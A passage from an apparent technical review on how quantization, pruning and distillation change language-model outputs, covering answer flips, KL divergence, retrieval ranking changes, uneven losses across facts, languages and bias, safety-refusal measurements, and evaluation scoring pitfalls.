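Suppose a model gets half of its questions right, and compression changes 10% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Compression then makes 5% of all answers go from right to wrong, and changes another 10% that were already wrong. If half of that 10% become right, the gains equal the losses and the score stays the same.

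These changes need not balance. At the same rates of change, compressing a model with 80% accuracy would turn 8% of its answers from right to wrong and only 2% from wrong to right, so accuracy would fall by six points. Heavy compression can also destroy the ability to answer at all, as it did when pruned models lost almost all their coding ability, and then few wrong answers can become right.

### Correct answers that both models share

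Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, measure the top left cell of the table. Their correctness agreement is the share of questions that both models answer correctly, which is 70% in the example above. If the two accuracies are A and B and the agreement is C, compression broke A − C of the answers and healed B − C, so

flip rate = A + B − 2C

The accuracies alone put loose limits on C. It cannot exceed the lower accuracy, and it cannot be less than A + B − 1, because two sets of correct answers must overlap if together they outnumber the questions. With accuracies of 76% and 75%, C could be anything from 51% to 75%, and the flip rate anything from 1% to 49%.

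Rababah and colleagues report that Vicuna-7B scored 52% on WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers per question, both before and after quantization to 6 bits. Agreement, the share of questions that both versions answered correctly, was only 29.4%, which corresponds to a flip rate of 45%. Two models guessing independently with 52% accuracy would have an agreement of 27% and a flip rate of 50%. Most of the flips therefore probably come from questions on which the model was nearly guessing. They are weak evidence of lost ability, because the model scored barely above chance before quantization.

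Some of the paper's other figures need correcting. Rababah and colleagues count everything outside the agreement as a flip, so they take an agreement of 68.2% to mean a flip rate of 31.8%. This wrongly includes questions that both models missed. With the accuracies they list for that pair, 80.8% and 71.0%, the flip rate is 15.4%. Quantization may not have caused all of these flips. The model's accuracy dropped by almost ten points at 8 bits and then hardly changed down to 4 bits, so they may have tested the baseline under different conditions.

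### Comparing probabilities without an answer key

Counting flips requires knowing the right answers. A firm with thousands of customer emails and no answer key can instead compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. KL divergence summarises the difference at one position in the text:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) · ln(p(i) / q(i))

Here p(i) is the baseline's probability for token i, q(i) is the compressed model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The sum weights each token by p(i), so the result mostly reflects tokens that are likely under the baseline.

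Suppose a text begins "The doctor decided to" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Baseline | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| raise | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| lower | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For version 1, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.112 − 0.089 + 0 ≈ 0.022. For version 2, it is −0.091 + 0.115 + 0 ≈ 0.024. Version 1 has the smaller divergence, but its most likely word has changed from "raise" to "lower", while the most likely word in version 2 is still "raise".

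Both models read the same text, so they predict each token from the same preceding words. Evaluation software averages the divergence between their predictions over all positions. Over many positions, a higher average means more changed answers. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and the flip rate on MMLU.

The share of tokens that change at a given KL divergence depends on the text. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the most likely token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. For a given model and text, the share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so four times the divergence meant about twice as many changes. If compression shifts the model's scores slightly, the top token's lead changes in proportion to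 the shift, while KL divergence grows with its square.

The multiplier on the square root of the KL divergence ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. A KL divergence of 0.04, whose square root is 0.2, could therefore mean that anywhere from 2.6% to 11.3% of the most likely tokens had changed. The multiplier was lowest on GSM8K solutions, where most tokens are almost certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

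KL divergence works well for ranking compressed versions of one model on one text, but poorly for comparing figures from different reports. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. The copy with the lower divergence had more changed tokens in only 0.2% of pairs within one model and text, but in 10.8% of pairs across different models and texts. For total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the rate across models and texts was 1.3%. Total variation is also easier to interpret, because its average was usually close to the share of changed tokens.

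The calculation can go wrong when two models are very similar. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard routine in PyTorch, a programming library, was least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original. In 16-bit arithmetic, it can return negative or infinite values for individual tokens. Felicio recommends computing the models' final scores in 32-bit precision, because 16-bit rounding creates exact ties between the top two tokens.

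### Why perplexity can stay flat

Perplexity depends only on the probability a model gave to the token that came next. In the doctor example, if the next word was "stop", all three models gave it a probability of 0.1, so their perplexity on that word is the same, although version 1 now favours the opposite treatment.

Changes in token probability can also cancel between positions. Suppose the baseline gives two successive tokens a probability of 0.4 each, and the compressed model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The product is 0.16 for both models, so both have a perplexity of 1/√0.16 = 2.5. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so it cannot cancel between positions.

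When Dutta and colleagues compared quantized models with their baselines token by token on Wikipedia text, the differences in log probability looked like random noise centred on zero. Such noise leaves perplexity unchanged, however large it is. They consider this a good analogy but do not claim that compression actually adds such noise. A clear rise in perplexity still indicates damage, but a model's predictions can change while its perplexity stays flat.

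### Text that resembles the calibration set

Both measures also depend on which text the evaluator chooses. Text like the calibration set tends to make the compressed model look better than it is, because the compression method kept errors small on that kind of text. A test on such text also misses errors that appear only on other kinds. For example, Lin and colleagues' GPTQ model did well on medical abstracts but not on emails.

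Felicio faced this problem because four of the compression methods used calibration passages from the same part of a Wikipedia collection as two of the test texts. Felicio therefore repeated the comparison with C4 as calibration text, and the relation between KL divergence and changed tokens held. This check did not measure how much the overlap lowers the divergence.

A compressed model's KL divergence from the baseline varies with the text, so a difference between familiar and unfamiliar text doesn't by itself show that the calibration text caused it. A second version, compressed to the same number of bits by plain rounding, provides a comparison because rounding uses no calibration text. If the calibrated version is much closer to the baseline than the rounded one on familiar text but no closer on unfamiliar text, its good result came from the familiar text's resemblance to the calibration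 text.

### How large a lead protects the top choice

Many systems only use a model's top choice, such as the most likely answer or the best-matching document. A simple rule gives the lead that the top choice needs to be safe from quantization. Let s₁ be the highest score, s₂ the second highest, and ε the largest amount by which quantization changes any score. In the worst case, the top score falls by ε and a rival's rises by ε. The top choice still wins if

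s₁ − ε > s₂ + ε, or equivalently s₁ − s₂ > 2ε

The remaining answers have original scores no higher than s₂, so the rule covers them too. Here ε is the error in the final scores, after the rounding errors in the weights have passed through the whole model.

Suppose the top two scores are 0.80 and 0.77. If ε is 0.01, the first can fall to 0.79 and the second can rise to 0.78, so their order cannot change. If ε is 0.02, they could become 0.78 and 0.79 and swap places. They might not swap, because both scores could rise together or change by less than ε. The order is certain to stay the same only when the lead is larger than 2ε.

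*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rule is old and uses it to explain why quantization disturbs search results much more than classifications.

### Why search results change more than classifications

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. A retrieval model, the kind used in search, converts the query and each document into a list of numbers, then ranks the documents by how similar their lists are to the query's. Zhou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits and counted how often the top choice changed.

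| Model | Top class changed | Top search result changed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (images) | 2.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (text) | 4.3% | 33.4% |

The image models did both tasks with the same weights. The text figures compare a model trained further for classification with the original retrieval model. In a stricter test, Zhou and colleagues used the same Qwen model and the same embeddings of three datasets for both tasks. The result was similar, with the top choice changing for 8.6% of inputs in classification and 41.2% in search.

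They attribute the difference to training. Classifier training compares the correct class with all the others at every step, which pushes the correct class well ahead. Retrieval training compares a relevant document only with a sample of irrelevant ones. Nothing in this training pushes the best document for a query ahead of the second best, and the two may never be compared. The measured leads fit this explanation. At 4 bits, 86% of classification inputs had a lead of at least 2ε, but only 3.5% of search queries did. The typical lead was 5.7 times the safe minimum in classification and less than a tenth of it in search.

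More than half of the top search results nevertheless remained. Here ε is the largest error across thousands of documents, and the errors that affect the top few results are usually much smaller.

Better quantization methods reduced the problem, but 4-bit quantization still changed between 14% and 46% of top search results across six methods and eight models. The lowest figures come from text models that Zhou and colleagues tested only on search. For the three models in the table, which they also tested as classifiers, the range was 23% to 46%. The image search was an artificial task, in which the model looked for pictures similar to one from the same collection, so the text results are a better guide to real search systems.

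*When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) offers evidence from a related setting, vector search, for the link between leads and changed answers. An estimate based on small leads and large errors ranked search configurations by how often their results changed, with a correlation of about 0.95, but it overstated the rates themselves by an average of 25 percentage points.

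### How many changed results do harm

A changed search result may be just as good as the old one. Zhou and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, in a collection where each caption has exactly one correct picture. In the larger of two versions, quantization to 4 bits changed the top picture for 24.6% of captions, while the share with the correct picture on top fell only from 59.8% to 59.1%. The changes divide as follows:

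- **Broken:** 6.5% of captions lost the correct picture.
- **Healed:** 5.7% gained it.
- **Wrong before and after:** for the remaining 12.4%, one wrong picture replaced another.

Half of the changes were therefore not flips at all, and the flips nearly cancelled.

They also tested a system that finds five passages and uses a second model to answer a question from them. They quantized only the model that encodes the query, using plain rounding to 4 bits, and the wording of 731 of 2,255 answers changed, almost a third. Of these, 106 went from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 1.6 points and the flip rate was 7.8%.

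The lead can also help after deployment, when the baseline's answers aren't available for comparison. Zhou and colleagues run both models once on a set of unlabelled inputs and use the results to set a minimum lead. The system accepts the quantized model's answer only when its lead exceeds that minimum. At one setting, it accepted 85% of image classifications, of which only 1.5% differed from the baseline's. For text search, it accepted only 11% of queries. The guarantee holds only if later inputs resemble those used to set the minimum.

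### Are flips harmless noise?

A critic may say that flips don't matter if losses and gains cancel, and some flips surely are noise. A model that barely prefers one option may have been right by luck, and even an unchanged model can flip some answers when run twice. The definition of a flip excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, but KL divergence and counts of changed tokens or search results include changes that don't affect correctness.

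Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction. If V is the number of flips, f the share of them that are healed answers, and N the number of questions, then

net change = V × (2f − 1) / N

If 60 of 1,000 answers flip, the score stays the same when half of the flips are from wrong to right and falls by 1.2 points when 40% are. The researchers tested 28 quantized versions of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Across all versions, benchmark scores tended to be lower when KL divergence was higher, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the baseline, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. In that group, KL divergence was still related to the number of flips but not to their direction. Perplexity and the share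 of unchanged top tokens predicted scores no better.

This result is partly expected, because versions that all score nearly the same are hard to rank by any measure, and each group had only 16 or 17 members. But people usually choose between versions like these, and the finding means that a slightly lower KL divergence is not a good reason to prefer one. KL divergence did not help with individual questions either. Nikolić and colleagues took coding problems that only one of two quantized versions solved and picked the version with the lower divergence on each problem. That version had solved the problem only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than expected by chance.

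Large divergences are more informative. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with added noise kept their baseline accuracy while KL divergence stayed below 0.01, and lost accuracy steadily above that. By Felicio's multipliers, a divergence of 0.01 would still change between about 1% and 6% of the most likely tokens, so the text can change even when accuracy does not. Models with the same divergence can also differ in accuracy. Felicio found two pruned versions of a Gemma model with equal divergence on GSM8K and almost equal shares of changed tokens, but one had lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8.

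Dutta and colleagues argue that flips are a sign of worse writing. They had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 two-part questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 7.43 out of 10 before quantization and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterward, and among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to lose more. Some smaller models scored higher after quantization, which the researchers attributed to grading noise. That noise could also explain some of the losses. The researchers also read the answers and found more mistakes and ignored instructions in those from the compressed versions, but they knew which model had written each answer and chose which examples to report. They describe flips as "only a warning" that may or may not lead to visible harm.

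A broken answer means that the compressed model failed a question that the baseline passed under the same test conditions. One broken answer is not enough to show that the model has lost an ability. The model can also lose an ability with little change in its overall score, because healed answers offset broken ones. In the first table, the overall score would be 75% whether the 60 broken answers were spread across every topic or were all about drug doses while the 50 healed ones were about geography.

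Flips can also cause problems when no ability is lost, if someone relied on the baseline's particular answers. Suppose a hospital had doctors check 1,000 of the original model's answers and then switched to a compressed version with the same accuracy and a flip rate of 12%. Of the answers the doctors had marked correct, 60 would now be wrong, and the hospital could not identify them from the accuracy score.

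## Which knowledge, skills and groups lose most

Answers that compression breaks do the most harm when they are concentrated in one language or one kind of task. In studies so far, losses tend to be largest when the model has to recall a fact unaided or write out a long solution, and smallest on the multiple-choice tests that researchers most often use to check compressed models.

### What pruned image classifiers forget

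Researchers documented uneven losses in image classifiers before large language models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several levels of sparsity on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% lowered average accuracy to 72.60% and raised the number of such classes to 637.

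The test for each class had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would qualify by luck. False alarms could explain most of the 58 classes that shifted when the researchers merely stored the weights at 16 bits, but not the 170.

Hooker and colleagues also identified the images for which the usual prediction differed between pruned and unpruned networks. These images were already hard for the unpruned network, which got 39.81% of them right, against 76.75% of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also found that 44% of the affected images, against 9% of the others, required telling apart similar classes, such as two kinds of crab. Many of the changes therefore resemble the flips on questions where a language model was nearly guessing, but others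 are real losses on unusual or difficult cases.

Pruning also hurt image classifiers more on altered images than on ordinary ones. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) measured how many weights could be removed before accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. For the network VGG16, the limit was 98.0% on ordinary images and 80.9% on images with noise, blur or simulated weather, so it had to keep almost ten times as many weights for the altered images. For another network, WRN16-8, the limit fell only from 98.0% to 95.7%. The test on ordinary images did not reveal this difference between the networks. In a smaller network, including altered images in the retraining recovered much of the loss, although the new alterations used in the test were of the same broad types as those used in retraining.

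Compression does not always reduce robustness. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) compared six pruning methods and confirmed that the two traditional ones made classifiers worse on altered images. But "lottery ticket" methods matched or beat the unpruned networks. These methods either repeatedly prune and retrain a network or search for a good sub-network among random, untrained weights. Wanda and GPTQ compress a finished model without retraining it, so this result is weak evidence that they preserve robustness.

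### Recalling a fact and recognising one

Compressed language models lose facts sooner when they have to produce the answer themselves. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, asked compressed Vicuna models trivia questions and accepted a model if it kept at least 95% of the original's score. Pruned models met this standard at 20–25% sparsity but failed at 30–35%, although perplexity did not change significantly up to at least 45%. With the 2:4 pattern, scores fell by half or more. Even 8-bit quantization lowered scores by 8–10%, so it is not harmless for every model and task.

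The decline was smaller on MMLU, where the model only has to choose among four options. Within MMLU, scores fell more in the humanities and social sciences than in science and maths.

Jaiswal and colleagues then put a relevant document in the prompt, so that the model could find the answer instead of remembering it. Pruned models still did this well with half their weights removed, and could still summarise text. Pruning seems to damage stored facts more than the ability to use facts in the prompt. A system that looks up documents for every question may therefore lose less than one that relies on the model's memory. However, heavier compression hurt the handling of long documents more than short ones.

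### Reasoning and instruction following

UniComp, von Rad and colleagues' comparison of compression methods on more than 40 datasets, concluded that factual recall largely survives while other abilities decline. The methods included distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. The table shows percentage retention for Llama 3.1 8B. The Minitron model is a distilled version with about half the parameters.

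| Method | Knowledge | Multilingual and bias | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 85.5 | 73.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 61.1 | 51.7 | 30.7 | 43.5 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97.2 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 96.5 |
| Minitron-Width | 95.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 44.7 |

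"Factual recall" describes the knowledge column only loosely, because the column averages multiple-choice tests, some of them about commonsense. The model always sees the answer options, so guessing raises its score. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, MMLU accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, a retention of 66%. Since guessing earns 25%, the margin over guessing fell from 36.4 points to 15.6, a retention of 43%. On GSM8K and MATH-500, where guessing earns almost nothing, the same model kept 25% of its score. Written reasoning did suffer more than knowledge, but the gap is smaller than it appears in the table.

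At 4 bits, AWQ and GPTQ left Llama's MMLU score within 0.2 points of the original, but its MATH-500 score fell from 30.2% to 22.0% with AWQ and 19.8% with GPTQ. This contrast does not depend on guessing. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so even the smaller drop is about three standard errors. Qwen2.5 7B's MATH-500 score fell less, from 75.6% to 72.2% with AWQ and 72.6% with GPTQ, which could be chance.

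Model size also affects how much performance is lost. In reasoning models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, pruning left as little as 6–25% of the GSM8K score, and quantization lowered the score by up to 30%.

The instruction scores come from IFBench alone. With 300 prompts and a baseline score of 28.3%, each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so GPTQ's three-point drop may be noise. The distilled model's fall to 12.7% is too large to be noise. It kept 95% of its knowledge score but less than half its score for following precise instructions, a loss that a knowledge test would not detect.

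### Languages other than English

The multilingual column mixes two different tests. One is a version of MMLU in 14 languages, and the other is BBQ, a test of social bias. Comparing the multilingual test with ordinary MMLU gives a clearer picture of what happened to Llama:

| Method | English MMLU | 14 languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.4% | 56.0% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 61.4% | 49.3% |
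| AWQ, 4 bits | 61.2% | 54.2% |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Minitron-Width | 58.0% | 42.5% |

GPTQ did not lower the English score, but it lowered the score across the 14 languages by almost seven points. The distilled model shows a similar pattern with larger losses. But the model pruned with Wanda kept slightly more of its multilingual score (73%) than of its English score (66%), so these figures do not support the paper's claim that pruning harms other languages disproportionately. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different questions. Von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training text.

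Two other studies reached opposite results on which bit width does more harm. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that 8-bit quantization largely preserved accuracy, while 4-bit quantization reduced it significantly when the input was not in English. *OWL* (2025), which tests whether models recognise passages from books, found the reverse for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. That model lost up to 25 points on translated passages at 8 bits but often matched the unquantized version at 4 bits. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was stable at both bit widths.

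More precise weights should not do worse, so the 8-bit result could come from a fault in that file or in the software that ran it. Anyone using that 8-bit model for translated text would have had a much worse model than its bit width suggests. Running the same questions in English and in each language the model will be used in would reveal the problem.

### Popular facts and obscure ones

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that compressed models often lose a larger share of popular facts than of obscure ones. This is surprising because a model meets a famous person thousands of times in training and an obscure one only a few times, so its knowledge of the obscure one should be weaker. The image studies, in which pruning did the most damage on unusual cases, also suggested that obscure facts would be lost first.

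One study compressed three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters in 35 ways each, for 105 combinations. Its main test was PopQA, about 14,000 questions with written answers. It ranked the questions by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page receives and split them into equal thirds, called head (most popular), middle and tail. For each third, it calculated retention and subtracted the retention for the whole test. For example, if a compressed model keeps 70% of its score overall but 65% on the head, the head's shift is −5 points.

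On PopQA, the shift for the head (questions about popular subjects) was negative in 92 of the 105 combinations, and the tail's shift was better than the head's in 104. The compressed models still answered more head questions than tail questions correctly, except where compression had removed nearly all their accuracy. But they had lost a larger fraction of their original accuracy on the head than on the tail.

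The size of the effect depends on the method. With 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant, every group's retention was within 5.3 points of the overall figure. When half the weights were removed, retention was 16.5 to 28.4 points above the overall figure for the tail and 1.3 to 13.8 points below it for the head.

The result only partly holds on a second dataset, Head-to-Tail, which has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics. The tail did better than the head in 82 combinations, but the head's shift was negative in only 49, fewer than half of all combinations. The evidence contradicts the idea that compression mainly erases obscure facts, but it does not establish that popular facts always suffer most.

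Guessing may explain part of the pattern. A model can sometimes guess the answer to a question, such as a person's occupation or country, from the name alone. Suppose a model answers 45% of head questions correctly (40 points from stored facts and 5 from guesses) and 15% of tail questions (5 points from stored facts and 10 from guesses). If compression destroys half the stored facts and leaves the guesses unchanged, the head score falls to 25%, which is 56% of its original value, and the tail score falls to 12.5%, which is 83% of its original value. The tail appears to survive better even though compression destroyed the same share of facts in both groups. This is a conjecture, but it would also explain why the effect varies between datasets whose questions are easier or harder to guess.

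### Lost facts and the model's confidence

Wu and colleagues also counted the correct answers that became wrong after compression, and found many even when compression was mild. After 4-bit GPTQ, Llama 3.1 8B missed 22.3% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly. The figure was 22.6% after Wanda removed 30% of the weights, and 53.0% after 3-bit GPTQ. In UniComp, by contrast, 4-bit GPTQ kept 99.9% of the same model's multiple-choice knowledge score. Part of the difference may be that Wu and colleagues tested a weaker compressed model, since their version of GPTQ raised perplexity from 7.13 to 8.45 while AWQ raised it only to 7.52. Newly correct answers also offset some of the loss in the overall score. Still, a good MMLU result is poor evidence that a model can recall the same facts without answer options.

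Low confidence might help a user spot the broken answers. The researchers defined confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that long answers are not penalised. They used a fifth of the questions to rescale it to match how often the model was right. After 4-bit GPTQ, the median confidence on Llama's broken answers was 0.60 for head facts, 0.56 for middle facts and 0.50 for tail facts.

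Even a well-calibrated model makes some errors at these moderate confidence levels. But a system that sends only low-confidence answers to a person, say those below 0.3, would let most of these errors through. The higher confidence on popular facts appeared in only 55 of the 105 combinations on PopQA, so it is not a general rule.

Expected calibration error, a common measure of the average gap between confidence and accuracy, can improve even when a model gets worse. It fell after compression in 100 of the 105 PopQA combinations, and some of the largest drops came from models that had collapsed. A model that is almost never right still has a small gap if its confidence is also close to zero.

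### Bias that cancels in the average

Averages can hide changes in social bias, just as net accuracy hides flips. Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, whose sentences link occupations to male or female pronouns, and measured how often a model preferred the stereotypical version. With 3-bit OmniQuant, this preference rose by about 6 percentage points for sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 for those with female pronouns, while the overall score hardly changed. Removing 15% of the layers shifted the two preferences by about +7 and −9 points.

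Results for single occupations show larger changes but are less reliable. After SparseGPT pruned Llama in the 2:4 pattern, the stereotypical preference for "secretary" fell by 53.1 points (95% confidence interval −77.7 to −14.1), while the overall score fell by 2.2. WinoBias has 40 occupations, and the researchers reported the largest changes from many models and methods, so some extreme values would appear by chance. They acknowledge that firm claims about small groups would need to correct for this selection.

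BBQ covers more kinds of identity, including disability. Its overall score moved by no more than about 5 points in any combination. Qwen's largest subgroup change was an increase of 37.5 points on questions about Down's syndrome, but the interval runs from −17.3 to +74.4, so the true change could be zero or negative. To measure changes for a particular group, an evaluator needs enough questions about that group.

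### Refusing harmful requests

Whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests depends on the combination of model and compression method. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, built a set of 1,067 difficult prompts and used another language model to judge whether each reply was safe. These judgments matched those of human experts 92% of the time. The table shows the percentage of safe replies.

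| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. Llama was also safer with AQLM at 2 bits than with QuIP# at 4, so fewer bits did not always mean less safety. Human graders found that unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5% in the 2-bit QuIP# version of Llama, and gibberish or repetitive replies rose from 0.7% to 6.3%.

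The measured loss of safety depends heavily on the type of test. A version of Llama deliberately altered to remove its tendency to refuse gave safe replies 63.3% of the time, against 93.1% for the original. Yet both versions scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. SafetyBench measures whether a model can recognise the safe option, which is weak evidence of what it will write when someone asks for something harmful.

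A compressed model's scores for general ability cannot replace direct tests of its reliability. Von Rad and colleagues compared overall performance with six kinds of reliability across 17 combinations of model and compression method. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics tracked performance closely, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90, but the correlation for safety was −0.04. After Wanda removed half of each model's weights, Llama kept all of its safety score but 40% of its reasoning score, while Qwen kept 77% of its safety score and 79% of its reasoning score. The correlations for fairness and privacy were 0.36 and 0.33. Neither was significant, but with only 17 combinations a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so both could still be moderately related to performance.

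Compressing a model's key-value cache can reduce its refusals, just as compressing its weights can. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, and many systems quantize it to save space. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) tested eleven models on 1,894 prompts. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed varied between model families, and no setting was safe for all of them.

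Most of this evidence is in English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto) extended safety tests to Korean and Arabic and fairness tests to French, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, and found that quantization consistently reduced both safety and fairness. The calibration text may also affect safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) warns that the content of the datasets used in quantization can introduce safety risks, so it makes sense to test refusals again after changing those datasets.

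### Long inputs and many steps

Small errors can add up over a long task. Suppose an agent must complete 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent finishes about 61% of its tasks (0.99⁵⁰). If compression lowers the success rate per step to 98%, it finishes only about 36%, though a test of single steps would show a loss of just one percentage point. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller.

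*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* found that losses at 4 bits tended to grow with the length of the input, whereas 8-bit models lost little at any length. The size of the loss varied considerably between models and tasks. Because losses can grow with length, short prompts are a poor test of a model that will read whole contracts.

The clearest evidence that compression harms long reasoning is that a model's AIME score halved when Xiang and colleagues pruned it to 50% sparsity. In UniComp's MATH-500 results, only Llama shows a clear loss at 4 bits.

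The evidence is thinnest for agents. Migdał found a loss at 2 bits on 89 programming tasks, but that is too few tasks to rule out a loss of several points at 4 bits. Anyone planning to use a compressed model as an agent should therefore test it on complete tasks of the kind it will perform.

### Which test shows which loss

The table lists tests that can reveal each kind of loss. The evidence column addresses whether compression causes that loss, but an individual compressed model may not have it.

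| Kind of loss | Test that shows it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | Questions with written answers, such as PopQA, split by popularity | Strong for pruning, moderate at 4 bits; datasets disagree about which facts lose most |
| Multi-step reasoning | Hard problems with written solutions, such as MATH-500 or AIME | Strong at 50% sparsity; depends on the model at 4 bits |
| Programming | Running the model's programs against tests | Strong for heavily pruned models calibrated on web text |
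| Other languages | The same questions in English and in each language of use | Moderate at 4 bits; conflicting at 8 bits and for pruning |
| Following instructions | Prompts with checkable requirements, such as IFBench | Moderate for pruning and distillation, weak for quantization |
| Long inputs | The same task at several input lengths | Moderate at 4 bits, mainly from one study of five models |
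| Agent tasks | Complete tasks with many steps | Weak; one small test of one model |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Written replies to harmful prompts | Strong that losses occur; no method is safest for every model |
| Social bias | Separate scores for each group | Moderate for male and female pronouns, weak for smaller groups |
| Warning signs of error | Confidence on broken answers | Moderate; three models of similar size |
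| Noisy or altered inputs | The same test with and without alterations | Strong for image classifiers, limited for language models |

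## Checking format, files and serving software

A compressed model can fail a test even if it still has the ability the test measures. Its answer may be right but in a form that the scoring program cannot read. Errors in the model file, or in the software that prepares the prompt and runs the model, can also cause failures. Any of these problems can lower a score as much as real damage does, and most are easier to fix.

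### The same answers under two scoring rules

Singh raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6% by scoring the same outputs with a looser rule for extracting the final number. The usual test software includes both this rule and a stricter one, which does not accept a dollar sign before the number, as in "$18". The model often wrote its answers that way. The stricter rule rejected 617 of 1,000 answers, although another extraction program scored 336 of them as correct.

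If compression made a model write the dollar sign more often, its score under the strict rule would drop, and the drop could be mistaken for a loss of mathematical ability. Scoring the original and compressed models with the same rule does not remove this risk, because they may break the rule at different rates.

Changing a prompt setting can flip about as many answers as compression does. Singh changed one setting at a time for the uncompressed model and counted flips on 200 GSM8K questions. Turning off the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, flipped 32.0% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 10 points. Ten 4-bit versions of the model flipped 28.7% on average. On MMLU, turning off the template raised accuracy by 4.5 points. These figures come from one small model, but they show why the baseline and the compressed model need identical settings.

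A scoring fault that affects the original model can hide a loss from compression. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) dropped a maths benchmark for a 70-billion-parameter Llama because a parsing mismatch gave even the original model a score near zero, so no compressed version could have scored much lower. In *Broken on Arrival*, a study of downloadable model files, Patodiya (2026) found one coding problem that all 305 files in the main sample had failed. Its tests were slow and ran past the time limit when the scorer ran many at once. When Patodiya ran them one at a time, 275 of the files passed.

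### Rates to record for both models

Accuracy alone does not reveal these faults, but a few simple counts often do. Two of them concern JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, and tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to run a function, such as looking up an order.

| Rate | What to count | What a change may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Answers parsed | Outputs from which the scorer extracts an answer | A new answer format or an overly strict rule |
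| Valid JSON | Outputs that a JSON parser accepts and that have the required fields | Damaged structured output, or software that no longer enforces the fields |
| Correct tool calls | Calls that name an available tool and give it the right arguments | Lost ability, or a fault in the template or parser |
| Length limit reached | Outputs cut off at the maximum number of tokens | Loops, longer reasoning or a wrong template |
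| Repetition | The share of an output's words taken up by its most frequent six-word phrase | Loops, often at very low bit widths |
| Empty output | Outputs with no text | A template fault, or a parser that discards the answer |

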